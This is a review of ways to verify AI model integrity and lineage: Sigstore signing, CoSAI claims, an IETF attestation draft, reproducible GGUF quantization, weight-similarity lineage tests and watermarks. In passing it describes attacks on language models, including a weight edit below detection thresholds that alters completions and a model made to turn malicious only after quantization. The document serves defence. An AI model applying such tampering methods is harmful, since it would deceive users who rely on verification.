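Hashing during the download added almost no time, because the processor could hash data faster than the disk and network delivered it. Hashing the 140 GB afterwards added 53% to the time, because the files were too large to fit in memory and the server had to read them from disk again. These times exclude the signature check itself, which Meiklejohn and colleagues measured at only about 6 milliseconds.

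The two verifiable paths that Kliukovkin timed can also save time. Once a server had stored a 140 GB image, a new pod using a mounted volume answered its first request after 11.7 seconds, compared with 40.7 minutes when KServe downloaded the files again. But the first start took about twice as long as a plain download. A company that often adds copies of a model might therefore adopt a verifiable path for speed alone. Kliukovkin wrote the code for two of the four paths and tested everything on a single machine, so results on a large cluster could differ.

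Files can still change after a check at startup. Another container in the same pod, or an operator with access to the pod, could alter them on the shared disk. If only the model server restarts, it reuses the downloaded files without a new check. Mounting the files as read-only for the server reduces the risk, and a separate Sigstore tool has a prototype mode that keeps rechecking them. Gan and Ghodsi's method hashes the weights in GPU memory, which is closer to where they are used, but it still depends on the GPU keeping them unchanged afterward.

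### What the signer's name leaves open

CoSAI divides signed claims about models into three types:

- **Integrity claims** have the form "model X has this hash".
- **Provenance claims** have the form "process P produced model X from inputs I".
- **Property claims** have the form "model X has property P", such as a score on a benchmark.

Each type ends with the words "as attested by identity A". The signature proves that A made the claim, and users have to decide whether to believe A. If a claim turns out to be false, they can stop trusting that identity.

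An ordinary model signature contains only an integrity claim, so it doesn't show who trained the model. For example, NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* includes a screenshot of a "Signed" badge on the company's copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. NVIDIA signs models just before it publishes them in its NGC catalog. Users can therefore check that they have the files NVIDIA released, but they rely on NVIDIA to have obtained the right files from Meta.

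CoSAI also presents signing as protection for intellectual property, because nobody can pass off a model as the work of a company that signs everything it releases. But a thief can delete the company's signature and sign the same weights under another name. Dates in a transparency log might show that the company signed first, but the first signer didn't necessarily train the model.

The signature doesn't show which site delivered the files either. In the earlier example, the exact copy on the mirror site passes the same check as the original download. This is harmless as long as the user knows whose signature to expect.

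### Records that can fill the gaps

Publishers can attach further records to a signed model. Most of these records add a claim about the model's history, and the user still has to decide whether to trust whoever made the claim.

**Transparency logs** add a public record of when the signer signed and guard against the split views described earlier, but they contain no information about training.

**Build attestations** describe how someone made a file. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework for securing software production, defines records of the source code and the build environment. For a model, the build is the training run. Tan and colleagues say its record should contain the datasets and their hashes, the training code, the software versions, settings such as the learning rate, the type of hardware, and the start and end times. If the training system signs the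 record automatically, an employee can't easily rewrite it later. But an outsider can't check the record by repeating the run, which may have cost millions of dollars and might not produce identical weights.

**AI bills of materials** are inventories of the datasets, earlier models and software in an AI system. The CycloneDX and SPDX standards define formats for them. When someone finds a poisoned dataset, a company can search its inventories for every model that used it. But anyone can edit an unsigned bill of materials. Tan and colleagues would distribute it with signatures and scan reports.

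**C2PA manifests** follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity that is best known for labeling photos and videos. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* extends it to models. The publisher signs a manifest containing the hash of each model file and can store the manifest beside the files. The manifest can also list "ingredients", which for the hospital's fine-tuned copy would be the publisher's model and the medical text. The manifest for an image or text that a model produces can in turn list the model as an ingredient, so a reader could trace a picture back to the model and its training data. This works only if everyone involved records their ingredients truthfully.

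C2PA's format is less clear about add-ons such as LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that work only with their base model. C2PA's guidance lets publishers describe an adapter and its base model either as one fine-tuned model or as two models working together, so software that checks manifests has to handle both descriptions.

**Registry signatures** show which site distributed a file. McCann proposes that the publisher sign a package and the registry (the site that distributes it) then add a second signature. Users choose which registry's key to accept for each group of package names. This is meant to stop dependency confusion, an attack in which someone uploads a package to a public registry under the same name as a company's private package. The company's software may then install the public package because it has a higher version number.

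McCann compared eight software distribution systems and found none that required both signatures and made users' software check them. The proposal concerns software packages, but a company that keeps approved models on a private hub faces a similar risk. The proposal would not help against a compromised registry, because the attacker could use the registry's key.

### An IETF draft that links the records

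Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, proposes a chain of signed records that runs from the training data to each answer a model gives. The text is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit such a draft, and submission does not imply the IETF's approval. Sharif published the first version in March 2026 and a revision in August. The first version has five links:

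1. The **training record** contains the root of a Merkle tree over the hashes of all training documents.
2. The **weights record** contains a hash of the model's weights.
3. The **quantization record**, which is optional, links a compressed model to the original.
4. The **deployment record** links the weights to a server and to a new signing key.
5. The **answer signature** covers the hashes of the prompt and the answer, the hash of the weights, the time, and a number that the server never reuses.

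Each record contains the hash of the one before it. If *a*₁ is the training record and *a*₂ the weights record, then *a*₂ includes H(*a*₁), so nobody can replace *a*₁ without breaking the link. An auditor can start from a single answer and follow the hashes back to the training data.

The chain would be valuable to users of the API copy in the earlier example, who receive no files to check. Sharif mentions providers that quietly switch to a cheaper model. But the provider's own software writes the hash of the weights into each answer signature, so a dishonest provider could run the cheaper model, keep inserting the old hash, and still produce valid signatures. Only evidence from the hardware could reveal the switch, and the draft includes a field for such evidence.

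The training record has the same weakness, because the company that trained the model fills in the field stating whether all the data was licensed. The company can prove that a given document is in the tree, but the draft describes no way to prove that a document is absent, which is what a copyright holder would usually want to know.

Sharif acknowledges that a thief with the provider's root key could forge the entire chain. The draft therefore calls for special hardware to protect that key, and for separate keys for models, which last months, and for answers, which last days or weeks. It explicitly leaves out watermarks and fingerprints.

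*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examines the quantization record, which identifies the conversion program by its hash but doesn't describe how to build an equivalent one. An outsider on a different platform may therefore be unable to repeat the conversion.

### CoSAI's three maturity levels

Few organizations could introduce all these records at once, so CoSAI describes three levels of adoption. The hospital's fine-tuned model shows what each would involve:

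- **Level 1, basic artifact integrity:** The hospital signs its model files. A clinic can check that it received what the hospital released.
- **Level 2, signature chaining and lineage:** The hospital also links its signature to the publisher's signature on the original model. The clinic can follow the model back to its source, provided that it believes the hospital's claim about which model it started from.
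- **Level 3, structured attestations and policy:** The hospital adds signed records of its data, training process and test results. The clinic's software automatically rejects any model that lacks the records it requires.

The level the hospital can reach depends on its suppliers. If the original publisher has signed nothing, even a careful hospital cannot build a complete chain. It must then accept weaker evidence or do without the model. CoSAI recommends that systems handle such gaps and keep whatever partial checks remain possible.

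### The case for signing at model hubs

Meiklejohn and colleagues make the most detailed argument for signing models at the hubs where people download them. They begin with attacks that have already happened, including the impostor accounts, the leaked access tokens, and more than a hundred cases of malware that researchers found on Hugging Face. Users also have to trust a model's documentation, and nothing prevents an uploader from lying in it.

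According to the paper, hubs probably can't prevent such attacks, since security experts have tried to stop malware for decades and many of the attacks rely on deceiving people. The paper therefore proposes detecting them, using an approach modeled on the public certificate logs introduced after the DigiNotar break-in. Publishers would sign each model through Sigstore and watch its log for signatures they didn't make.

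To make signing easy, the hub would confirm publishers' identities and sign models by default during upload, as in the Kaggle prototype. It would then check the signature and could show users a "verified" label.

The paper addresses the objection that open models have more urgent problems, and that tools and formats are changing too fast for a lasting solution. It argues that hubs can adopt signing without changes to training frameworks. This answers the concern about changing tools reasonably well, since a hash works for any format. It is harder to settle whether other problems are more urgent, because a signature doesn't address bad training data or a badly behaved model.

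Sigstore's timings suggest that hashing is practical even for large models. Llama-3.1-405B, the largest model that Meiklejohn and colleagues tested, took about 32 minutes to hash and sign on a machine with 128 virtual CPUs, which is little computation compared with training such a model.

The paper gives less attention to a problem with the hub's double role. If the hub confirms publishers' identities, someone who takes control of it could confirm a false identity and sign a malicious model in a publisher's name. An independent login service would protect better against a compromised hub, but would add a step for every uploader.

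Signing also doesn't stop impostors. Someone could register a name that resembles a famous company's and sign a fake model with that account, and the hub could truthfully mark it as verified. Users would have to notice the wrong name. The paper warns that such measures could become a box-ticking exercise that gives a false sense of transparency.

### Proving what was in the training data

Meiklejohn and colleagues also propose that a company publish a short commitment to its training data when it releases a model. The company could later prove that a particular item was or wasn't in the data, without revealing anything else.

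An ordinary Merkle tree can't privately prove that an item is missing. If its entries are in alphabetical order, the company can show the two entries on either side of the gap, but that reveals something about both. The proposal solves this with a verifiable random function (VRF). Only the holder of a secret key *sk* can compute the function, and its results look random. Each input has exactly one valid result, which anyone can check with the public key.

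For every item *D*, the company computes

position: *d* = H(VRF(*sk*, *D*))
entry: *h* = H(*D*, *r*), where *r* is a fresh random number.

The company puts each entry at its position in a Merkle tree and publishes the root. If a newspaper asks about an article, the company computes where the article would be, proves that position is correct, and shows whether the tree has an entry there. The company can't point to a different empty spot, because the VRF allows only one position for each item. The nearby entries reveal nothing useful, since their positions look random and *r* prevents anyone from guessing their content.

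Building the tree took 96 seconds for 100 million items, and making or checking a proof took tens of microseconds. The method is fast enough for large datasets, but it works only for exact matches. If the company had removed the newspaper's logo or a single comma from the article before training, the company could truthfully prove that the original version was absent.

A more basic problem, which the paper acknowledges, is that the company might train on items it left out of the commitment. The paper suggests three possible remedies. A regulator could inspect the full training record in confidence. The company could publish a zero-knowledge proof showing that it trained on the committed data without revealing the data, but no existing system is practical for large models. Or secure hardware could produce the commitment during training.

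### Which hubs sign models

NVIDIA has signed all its own models in the NGC catalog since March 2025. Users can verify them with Sigstore's tool and NVIDIA's public certificate. Users who follow NVIDIA's instructions download the certificate from the same NGC service as the model, so an attacker who controlled that service could replace both.

It is less clear how far Google's Kaggle has adopted OMS. OpenSSF wrote in July 2025 that it had integrated OMS into Kaggle, but the same case study describes a prototype. The AI security company HiddenLayer says only that NGC and Kaggle are "actively adopting" the standard. None of these accounts gives a date from which Kaggle signed all its models.

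Hugging Face lets publishers sign their uploads with GPG keys, an older kind of key pair that publishers must manage themselves. Meiklejohn and colleagues, citing studies from 2023 and 2024, report that fewer than 2% of its models use this option. One of these studies, *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024), also covered Maven, PyPI and Docker Hub, which distribute ordinary software. The figure predates version 1.0 of Sigstore's model-signing library and doesn't count OMS signatures, which publishers can upload as regular files. Nobody seems to have published a newer figure.

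The share may be so low because signing is voluntary, judging by software registries. Maven Central requires signatures for Java packages, so its packages have them. PyPI, the main site for Python packages, made them optional, and few publishers signed. Users couldn't verify many of the signatures that did exist, and PyPI dropped support for them in 2023. A model hub that relies on volunteers will probably get few signatures too, which is an argument for signing automatically during upload, as Meiklejohn and colleagues propose.

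Hugging Face relies more on scanning. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) lists its scans for malware, leaked passwords and keys, and dangerous files in pickle, a format that can run code when loaded. Outside scanners from Protect AI and JFrog add to these checks. Scanning can find malicious code in a correctly signed model, which a signature check would miss, but it can't show whether a harmless-looking model is the one its publisher released.

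### What laws and official guidance require

The main European laws require protection against tampering but don't specify that models must be signed. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their behavior by exploiting weaknesses. It mentions poisoned training data and poisoned pre-trained components, but leaves the choice of technical measures largely to the provider. Signing could be one of those measures, but it wouldn't be enough because it doesn't detect data poisoning.

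The EU's Cyber Resilience Act similarly requires digital products to protect their programs and settings from unauthorized changes. Sharif argues that the law covers models offered as online services and that signed answers would meet its requirements. This reading is doubtful because the law mainly covers products and the remote services they need to work, not every online service.

In April 2024 the US National Security Agency and partner agencies from several countries published nonbinding guidance for organizations that deploy AI systems built by others. It recommends using digital signatures and checksums to confirm where each part of a system comes from and that nobody has changed it. Organizations that follow this advice still depend on publishers to sign their models, which the guidance can't require.

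## Quantized, fine-tuned and merged copies of a signed model

Someone running the example model on a laptop will probably download a 3.5 GB quantized copy, usually from a third party, instead of the 14 GB original that the publisher signed. Quantization rewrites almost all of the weight data, so the copy's hash can't match the one in the publisher's manifest. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights, merging combines them with another model's, and pruning sets some of them to zero, so these also change the hash. Converting the files to another format does too, even if the weights' values stay the same. In every case the signature check fails just as it would for a tampered model.

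Whoever makes the copy can sign it. If a volunteer inserts the false fact about the moon landing while quantizing the model, the volunteer's signature is still valid and correctly shows who released the file. But it doesn't show that an honest conversion of the publisher's weights would have produced the same file.

Other people can repeat the quantization, though. If they start from the signed weights and get exactly the same file, the volunteer changed nothing else. Software developers already check programs this way, and in tests the Linux project Debian can rebuild more than 96% of its packages byte for byte. Liu and Tsai investigated whether the same approach works for quantized language models.

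### Rebuilding the most popular quantized models

A quantized file depends on much more than the original weights. Liu and Tsai write it as

*Q* = *T*(*W*, θ, *C*, *M*; *E*),

where *T* is the conversion and *Q* is the resulting file. The inputs are:

- *W*, the weights at full precision
- θ, the recipe, which sets the number format for each part of the model
- *C*, calibration data showing which weights matter most, which the quantizer gets by running the model on sample text
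- *M*, the tokenizer, chat template and other metadata
- *E*, the environment, meaning the version of the quantization program, how someone compiled it, and the type of processor

Their measure, the Independent Verifiability Rate, is the share of files that a third party can rebuild bit for bit from what the publisher has disclosed. In August 2026 they took the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories with GGUF models. Two contained no GGUF weights, leaving 198 repositories from 61 publishers. They read only the header of one file from each repository and searched the model cards (the description pages) for anything the header lacked.

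None of the 198 passed, because none recorded the full environment. This was partly because GGUF has no field for that information. Nineteen model cards named the version of the quantization program, but none named the compiler or the type of processor.

For 148 of the 198, the source weights and any calibration data were obtainable, so only the record of the environment was missing. This count is lenient for fine-tuned models because it accepts the parent model's published weights as the source. Only 111 repositories met a stricter rule requiring a full-precision GGUF file in the repository itself.

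### Why honest conversions can differ

The environment matters because of rounding. The quantization program in the study, llama.cpp, divides the weights into small blocks. It stores a scale for each block and a short code for each weight, and the weight is roughly the scale times the code. With a scale of 0.002, for example, the weight 0.0131 gets the code 7 and is restored as 0.014. The program searches for the scale that gives the smallest error over the whole block.

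When two scales are almost equally good, a tiny rounding difference can change which one is chosen. Suppose a computer keeps two significant digits and calculates 1.1 × 1.1 − 1.2. If it rounds after each step, 1.21 becomes 1.2 and the answer is 0. If it does both steps at once and rounds only at the end, the answer is 0.01. Compilers can use either method, depending on a setting called floating-point contraction. By default, a recent llama.cpp build combines the steps on arm64 processors, such as those in Apple's newer computers, but not on x86 processors, made by Intel and AMD.

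With default settings, Liu and Tsai got different files on the two kinds of processor for three of the four quantization types they tried. When they turned contraction off, all four matched. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 10.750 with contraction off and 10.744 with it on, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. In September 2026, llama.cpp still did not turn contraction off by default.

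### A trial with eight files

Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild real files from four of the repositories, all by one publisher, bartowski. Each repository included the full-precision weights, the calibration data, and 4-bit and 8-bit versions of the model. Its model card listed the llama.cpp version. The table shows how many of each model's tensors (the separate blocks of numbers in the file) matched on an x86 processor.

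| Model | Tensors | 4-bit, card only | 4-bit, with recipe | 8-bit, card only | 8-bit, with recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 335 | 260 | 335 | 299 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 335 | 260 | 335 | 299 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 441 | 341 | 441 | 393 | 441 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 339 | 170 | 170 | 339 | 339 |

The information on the card was enough to reproduce only one of the eight files. Most of the other mismatches came from the quantization recipe, meaning the precision chosen for each tensor. The publisher had kept some tensors at full precision and stored others with 5, 6 or 8 bits, although a label such as "Q4_K_M" suggests that everyone uses the same 4-bit settings. Once Liu and Tsai copied these choices from the header of the published file, seven of the eight files matched bit for bit. They also tried all 23 quantized versions that the publisher offers of the smallest model, and every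 one matched with the recipe after failing to match from its label alone.

On an arm64 processor, five of the eight matched, the 4-bit files only with contraction turned off. Two others failed because of a single tensor containing blocks of zeros, which the two kinds of processor store as different bytes with equal values. The 4-bit Qwen2.5-7B failed everywhere. The older version of llama.cpp used for it adapts to the exact processor it is compiled on, and none of the six configurations tried reproduced the publisher's.

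These comparisons cover only the weights, because the program also writes the calibration file's path on the publisher's computer into the model file's metadata. A user who compared whole-file hashes would have to remove such details first.

The calibration data was harder to reproduce. Starting from the same model and sample text, Liu and Tsai reproduced the calibration file's structure, but none of its 186 sets of values matched exactly, with a typical difference of about 0.005%. When they quantized the model with their own calibration data, 141 of the 335 tensors changed. Publishers therefore need to release the calibration file itself, not just instructions for making it.

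The survey's score of 0 out of 198 is consistent with the trial, in which most of the files matched, because the two had different requirements. The survey required publishers to have recorded the environment, whereas in the trial Liu and Tsai tried plausible environments until one worked. Three of the matching files were among the 198, so a verifier willing to guess can rebuild at least three of the surveyed files. Nobody has measured the rate for the rest. If no guess works, the verifier can't tell whether the file is malicious or the publisher merely used an unusual computer.

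### Why a close match isn't enough

A verifier might try to avoid this problem by accepting small differences. In one 4-bit model, legitimate conversions on different machines changed about 0.2% of the weights, mostly by tiny amounts. Changing a weight's code typically moved it about 20 times as far as these differences did, so crude tampering was easy to detect. But a verifier who doesn't know the environment used for the conversion has to accept differences as large as the largest a legitimate conversion can produce. In a model with 1.5 billion weights, that tolerance could hide about two million random one-step changes.

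Carefully chosen changes are more dangerous. Liu and Tsai slightly altered the numbers that represent a single word and got the model to complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". Every change was below the threshold, and all three of their statistical tests missed the attack. A similar attack on "two plus two equals" failed. Such attacks are still a problem for any check that tolerates small changes, including the layer-by-layer tolerances in Sharif's IETF draft.

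### A manifest for whoever quantizes the model

Liu and Tsai propose that whoever quantizes a model sign a manifest of the inputs to the conversion:

(H(*W*), θ, *C*, *E*, *M*)

The manifest should identify the exact calibration file by its hash. Independent rebuilders would repeat the conversion and publish signed reports in a transparency log, stating whether their result matched. Users could then check the log instead of repeating the conversion themselves. One honest rebuilder is enough to expose a bad file if honest conversions always give the same result. The proposal therefore also includes turning contraction off by default in llama.cpp.

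Checking a random sample of the file would be cheaper, but it works poorly against small changes. If an attacker has altered *m* of a file's *N* blocks and the verifier rebuilds *k* of them, the chance of finding the attack is

1 − C(*N* − *m*, *k*) / C(*N*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. A 7-billion-weight model has about 27 million blocks of 256 weights. To have a 95% chance of finding 100 altered blocks, the verifier must rebuild about 800,000. For a single altered block the verifier must rebuild 95% of the file, at which point it makes more sense to rebuild all of it.

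Even an exact match proves only that the quantizer converted the stated inputs honestly. If someone quantizes the secretly altered copy from the earlier example, anyone who rebuilds from the same altered weights will get the same file. Comparing H(*W*) with the original publisher's signed hash would expose that swap, but it wouldn't help if the publisher's own weights were malicious. In the *Mind the Gap* attack, the publisher prepares a model that behaves well at full precision and badly after an ordinary quantization. The quantizer converts it honestly, so every rebuild matches. A quantizer could also choose harmful calibration data or a malicious chat template. The manifest would record the choice, but someone would still have to notice that it was harmful.

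The evidence for the proposal is narrow. All the rebuilt models had at most 7 billion weights and came from a publisher that discloses more than most. Liu and Tsai tested only quantization on CPUs, but popular methods such as GPTQ and AWQ run on GPUs, where results may be harder to repeat.

### Testing whether a fine-tuned model descends from another

Rebuilding is impractical for the hospital's fine-tuned copy. An outsider would need the same training setup and the medical text, which the hospital probably can't share. Small rounding differences would also build up over thousands of training steps. Liu and Tsai couldn't reproduce calibration data, which is far simpler to compute. Merging is easier to repeat in principle, because it can be as simple as averaging two sets of weights. But the verifier would need every parent model and the exact proportions, and according to Cisco, organizations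 often keep no clear record of how they changed a model.

A statistical test can show whether two models share an ancestor without repeating any training. The simplest test measures the correlation between the two models' corresponding weights, which is high if one model came from the other and close to zero if they began from different random values. But a thief can defeat this test by shuffling the units inside a layer and adjusting the connections to match, which doesn't change any of the model's answers.

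Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, avoid this by comparing products of weights. In part of each layer, a matrix *W*ᵢₙ feeds the hidden units and a matrix *W*ₒᵤₜ reads from them. If the thief shuffles the units with a permutation *P*, the two matrices become *PW*ᵢₙ and *W*ₒᵤₜ*P*ᵀ. Their product stays the same:

*W*ₒᵤₜ*P*ᵀ*PW*ᵢₙ = *W*ₒᵤₜ*W*ᵢₙ = *M*.

Training gives these products a similar pattern along the diagonal in all models, related or not. The method therefore subtracts that part,

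*R* = *M* − (tr(*M*)/*d*) *I*,

where tr(*M*) is the sum of the diagonal entries, *d* is the matrix's width and *I* is the identity matrix. What remains is specific to one training run. The score is the average cosine similarity between the two models' *R* matrices over all layers, so it is 1 for identical models and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

Thakur and Khoury tested the score on small language models with about 30 million weights each:

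| Relation to the reference model | Pairs | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Quantized to 8 or 6 bits | 6 | 0.999 |
| Adapted with LoRA, then merged | 3 | 0.998 |
| Fine-tuned | 3 | 0.980 |
| 30–70% of weights pruned | 9 | 0.937 |
| Distilled (a new model trained to imitate its answers) | 3 | 0.002 |
| Trained independently | 21 | 0.003 |

The lowest score for any descendant was 0.855 and the highest for any other model was 0.004. Among public models, the chat version of LLaMA-2-7B scored 0.995 against its parent. CodeLlama, which Meta trained much further on code, scored only 0.336. Seven unrelated models of the same shape scored at most 0.0004. Shuffling the hidden units of public models removed more than 93% of the signal from a plain weight comparison but left the new score unchanged.

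In tests on even smaller networks that were not language models, the score also rose as the reference made up a larger share of a merged model. It can therefore indicate partial descent, but not which parts someone copied.

The gap between the scores is large, but it doesn't measure the error rate. A model is classed as related if it scores higher than every unrelated model available for comparison. With *n* unrelated models, the lowest possible *p*-value is 1/(*n* + 1). For LLaMA-2 that is 1/8, well above the usual threshold of 1/20. Enough comparison models are hard to find because few companies train models of exactly the same shape from scratch.

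A determined thief might also be able to erase the evidence. In one small network, Thakur and Khoury lowered the score to that of an unrelated model while increasing the network's error by only 1.5%. Nobody knows whether the increase would be as small for a large language model.

A high score also doesn't mean a model is safe. The secretly altered copy would score close to 1, since nearly all its weights are the publisher's. Swapping the two models doesn't change the score, so it can't show which model came first.

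### Other tests and their disagreements

Zhang, Xu and Zheng (2025) point out in *SELF* that an accuser can be dishonest too. Some earlier tests run both models on chosen inputs, so an accuser can search for inputs that make two unrelated models look alike. SELF uses only the weights, so there are no inputs to manipulate. It compares the singular values and eigenvalues of products of attention weights. These values also stay the same when a thief shuffles the model.

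*Training Leaves Traces* can only compare models with the same number and width of layers. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) uses singular values to compare models of different shapes and sizes. It also reports that existing measures fail to recognize even simple relationships, such as a common origin. This is hard to reconcile with Thakur and Khoury's results, in which a plain comparison of weights separated every pair before they shuffled the models. Results seem to depend heavily on which pairs are tested, so a perfect score on one benchmark is weak evidence of how a method will perform on another.

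Cisco's Model Provenance Kit, a free tool from April 2026, compares models' weights using five measures and combines the results into a score between 0 and 1. The measures include the direct correlation between weights, the geometry of the numbers that represent words, and the similarity of the small layers that keep values in range. Fine-tuning barely changes those layers. The tool ignores similarity between tokenizers because many unrelated models share one. But it compares the models' architectures first and can declare a match at that stage, which is odd because Cisco doesn't accept a shared architecture as evidence of descent.

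Cisco tested the tool on 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs, with a match threshold of 0.70. The tool misjudged four pairs, all of which Cisco attributes to extreme changes, such as shrinking a 12-layer model to 4 layers. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) reports an accuracy of 96.4% and an F1 score of 0.963, which reflects both missed and false matches. These figures imply three missed relationships and one false match.

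One false match in 56 is a good result for a single comparison. But the tool can also compare a model with a database of about 150 others. At the same rate, an original model would produce two or three false matches. The real rate may be lower, since Cisco deliberately chose difficult pairs.

### Provenance sets: searching many possible ancestors

Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, designed a method for searching many candidates at once. It needs only the models' answers:

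1. Give the same prompts to the suspect model and all the candidates, and measure how far each candidate's answers are from the suspect's.
2. Find the candidate that is closest compared with the average.
3. Randomly swap the distances among the candidates many times, and count how often chance alone produces a candidate that stands out as much. This gives a *p*-value.
4. If the *p*-value is at most α (for example, 0.05), add that candidate to the list of ancestors, remove it from the pool and repeat. Otherwise stop.

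If 𝒜 is the set of true ancestors and 𝒮 is the final list, the method guarantees that

Pr(𝒜 ⊆ 𝒮) ≥ 1 − α

as the number of prompts grows. In other words, with α = 0.05 the list contains every true ancestor at least 95% of the time. Qiu and colleagues tested this on 455 models from Hugging Face with up to 3 billion weights, using 100,000 prompts. When two of 50 candidates were true ancestors, the list contained both in 96% of cases and had 2.1 entries on average. The accuracy of methods that judge each pair separately fell as the number of candidates grew.

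The guarantee covers only missed ancestors, so a list of all 50 candidates would satisfy it. A developer accused of copying would care more about false matches. A further theorem rules these out, but only if every true ancestor is clearly closer to the suspect than every unrelated model. Unrelated models can also give similar answers if they were trained on the same data. The short lists in the experiments are encouraging, but they come from one collection of fairly small models.

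Other tests based on answers have been less accurate. *TokenPrint* (2026) ranked a pair from the same family above a pair from different families about 86% of the time. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) offers exact statistical tests for traces of the order in which a developer presented the training data. If the developer shuffled the data randomly, an independently trained model would reflect that order only by chance. The developer must have kept the order and be willing to use it as evidence, and the tests need either a lot of text from the suspect model or several newly trained models.

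### What counts as proof of descent

The tests also rely on different definitions of descent. Thakur and Khoury treat a distilled model as unrelated to its teacher because it inherits no weights. Cisco, in a set of definitions called the Model Provenance Constitution, counts distillation as descent, along with fine-tuning, merging, pruning and quantization. A distilled model could therefore score almost zero on one test and still be a descendant under Cisco's definitions. The difference could matter in a dispute over a license that forbids distillation.

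As proof, Cisco requires documentation from the developer, a direct check of the model files (for example, by matching hashes or repeating the derivation), or a recognized independent analysis. A similarity score alone is not enough. *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) shows why this caution is reasonable, using NVIDIA's Nemotron models, some of which NVIDIA openly built from Alibaba's Qwen models. Qwen models made up 12.0% of Cisco's catalog of 184 models but 20.9% of the closest matches to the Qwen-based Nemotrons. The pattern is clear for the group but would be weak evidence about any single model.

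The company VAIL found the same pattern in a separate test of the models' behavior. Qwen models also made up 20.4% of the models near the Nemotrons that NVIDIA had trained from its own weights, more than expected given their 14.9% share of the catalog. NVIDIA has used Qwen models to generate training data, which might explain the resemblance without any shared weights.

When the evidence is unclear, Cisco's rules label two models as independent. Cisco argues that a false match can lead directly to a legal accusation, while other checks will catch a missed match. This default is sensible for copyright disputes but riskier for security. If researchers find a backdoor in a popular model, a user who relies on the "independent" label might keep running a descendant that has the same backdoor.

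## How watermarks are embedded in weights and how well they last

Similarity tests compare finished models, so their error rates depend on which unrelated models are available for comparison. A publisher can instead choose a secret pattern, build it into the weights before release, and later look for it in a suspect model. If the publisher chose the pattern at random, anyone can calculate how often an unrelated model would match it by chance.

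### A secret matrix and an extra training loss

Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017), in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, introduced the first scheme of this kind, for image classifiers. The owner picks one layer of the network and averages its filters, which gives a list *w* of *M* numbers. The owner also picks a message of *T* bits and a secret matrix *X* with *T* rows and *M* columns. To read bit *j*, the owner multiplies each number in *w* by the matching entry in row *j* and adds up the results:

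*b*ⱼ = 1 if Σᵢ *X*ⱼᵢ*w*ᵢ ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise.

Any network produces some string of bits under this rule. To make it produce the chosen message, the owner adds a second term to the loss, the quantity that training reduces:

*E*(*w*) = *E*₀(*w*) + λ*E*ᵣ(*w*)

*E*ᵣ(*w*) = −Σⱼ [ *b*ⱼ log *y*ⱼ + (1 − *b*ⱼ) log(1 − *y*ⱼ) ], where *y*ⱼ = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σᵢ *X*ⱼᵢ*w*ᵢ)).

*E*₀ measures mistakes on the images, and λ sets how much the watermark counts (0.01 in the experiments). The value *y*ⱼ is a smooth version of the bit, between 0 and 1. Training needs this smoothness because it works by following slopes, and a rule that jumps from 0 to 1 has no slope to follow.

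Suppose that *w* has only four numbers, (0.2, −0.1, 0.3, −0.4), and that one row of *X* is (1, 2, −1, 0.5). The sum is −0.5, so *y* = 0.38 and the bit is 0. If the message requires a 1, the extra loss is 0.97. One training step of size 0.2 on this loss moves *w* to about (0.32, 0.15, 0.18, −0.34). The sum becomes 0.28, so the bit becomes 1. In the experiments *w* had 576 numbers, so each could change much less.

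Uchida and colleagues used a 256-bit message to compare three kinds of matrix on CIFAR-10. When each bit depended on a single number in *w*, or on the difference between two, the distribution of the weights changed visibly, which could alert a thief. A matrix of random numbers drawn from a bell curve spread every bit over all of *w* and left the distribution almost unchanged. The network marked this way misclassified 7.97% of the test images, against 8.04% for an unmarked one.

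The owner has to embed the mark during training. When Uchida and colleagues instead changed the weights of a finished network directly, without also training on images, a change strong enough to get all 256 bits right raised the error rate to 10.57%. The message should also have fewer bits than *w* has numbers, but this limit hardly matters in a language model, where a single layer can contain millions of weights.

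### The chance of a false match

A thief's changes may flip some of the bits, so the owner needs a threshold below 100%. Suppose that the owner claims a model if at least 75% of the 256 bits match, which is 192 bits. If each bit of an unrelated model is like the toss of a fair coin, the chance of a false match is a binomial tail:

Pr(*K* ≥ 192) = 2⁻²⁵⁶ Σₖ₌₁₉₂²⁵⁶ C(256, *k*) ≈ 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁶.

That is about one in four quadrillion. Even a search through a million unrelated models would almost certainly produce no false match.

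The calculation assumes that the bits are independent. If they came in 64 groups of four identical bits, the same threshold would give a false match about once in 26,000 models. The assumption holds when *X* is a random matrix, because each row is then an independent draw. For any fixed *w*, the sums are therefore independent too, and each is equally likely to be positive or negative. If each bit depends on only one weight, correlations between the weights carry over to the bits.

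The owner must also have chosen *X* without looking at the suspect model. Otherwise an accuser could search for a matrix that gives the desired message. Signature-bound watermarks are meant to prevent forged claims like this.

The experiments fit the coin-toss model. The unmarked network got 136 of 256 bits wrong (53.1%). Random guessing would get 128 wrong on average, with a standard deviation of 8.

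### Trigger inputs

An owner needs access to a model's weights to read a mark from them, and a thief who sells the model's answers over the internet won't give that access. In *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018) put the mark in the network's behavior instead. They collected 100 abstract images, gave each a random label such as "automobile", and mixed two of them into every batch of training images. To check a suspect model, the owner submits the images and counts how often the model returns the secret labels.

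| Data | Network | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy on trigger images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | Unmarked | 93.42% | 7% |
| | Marked from the start | 93.81% | 100% |
| | Marked after training | 93.65% | 100% |
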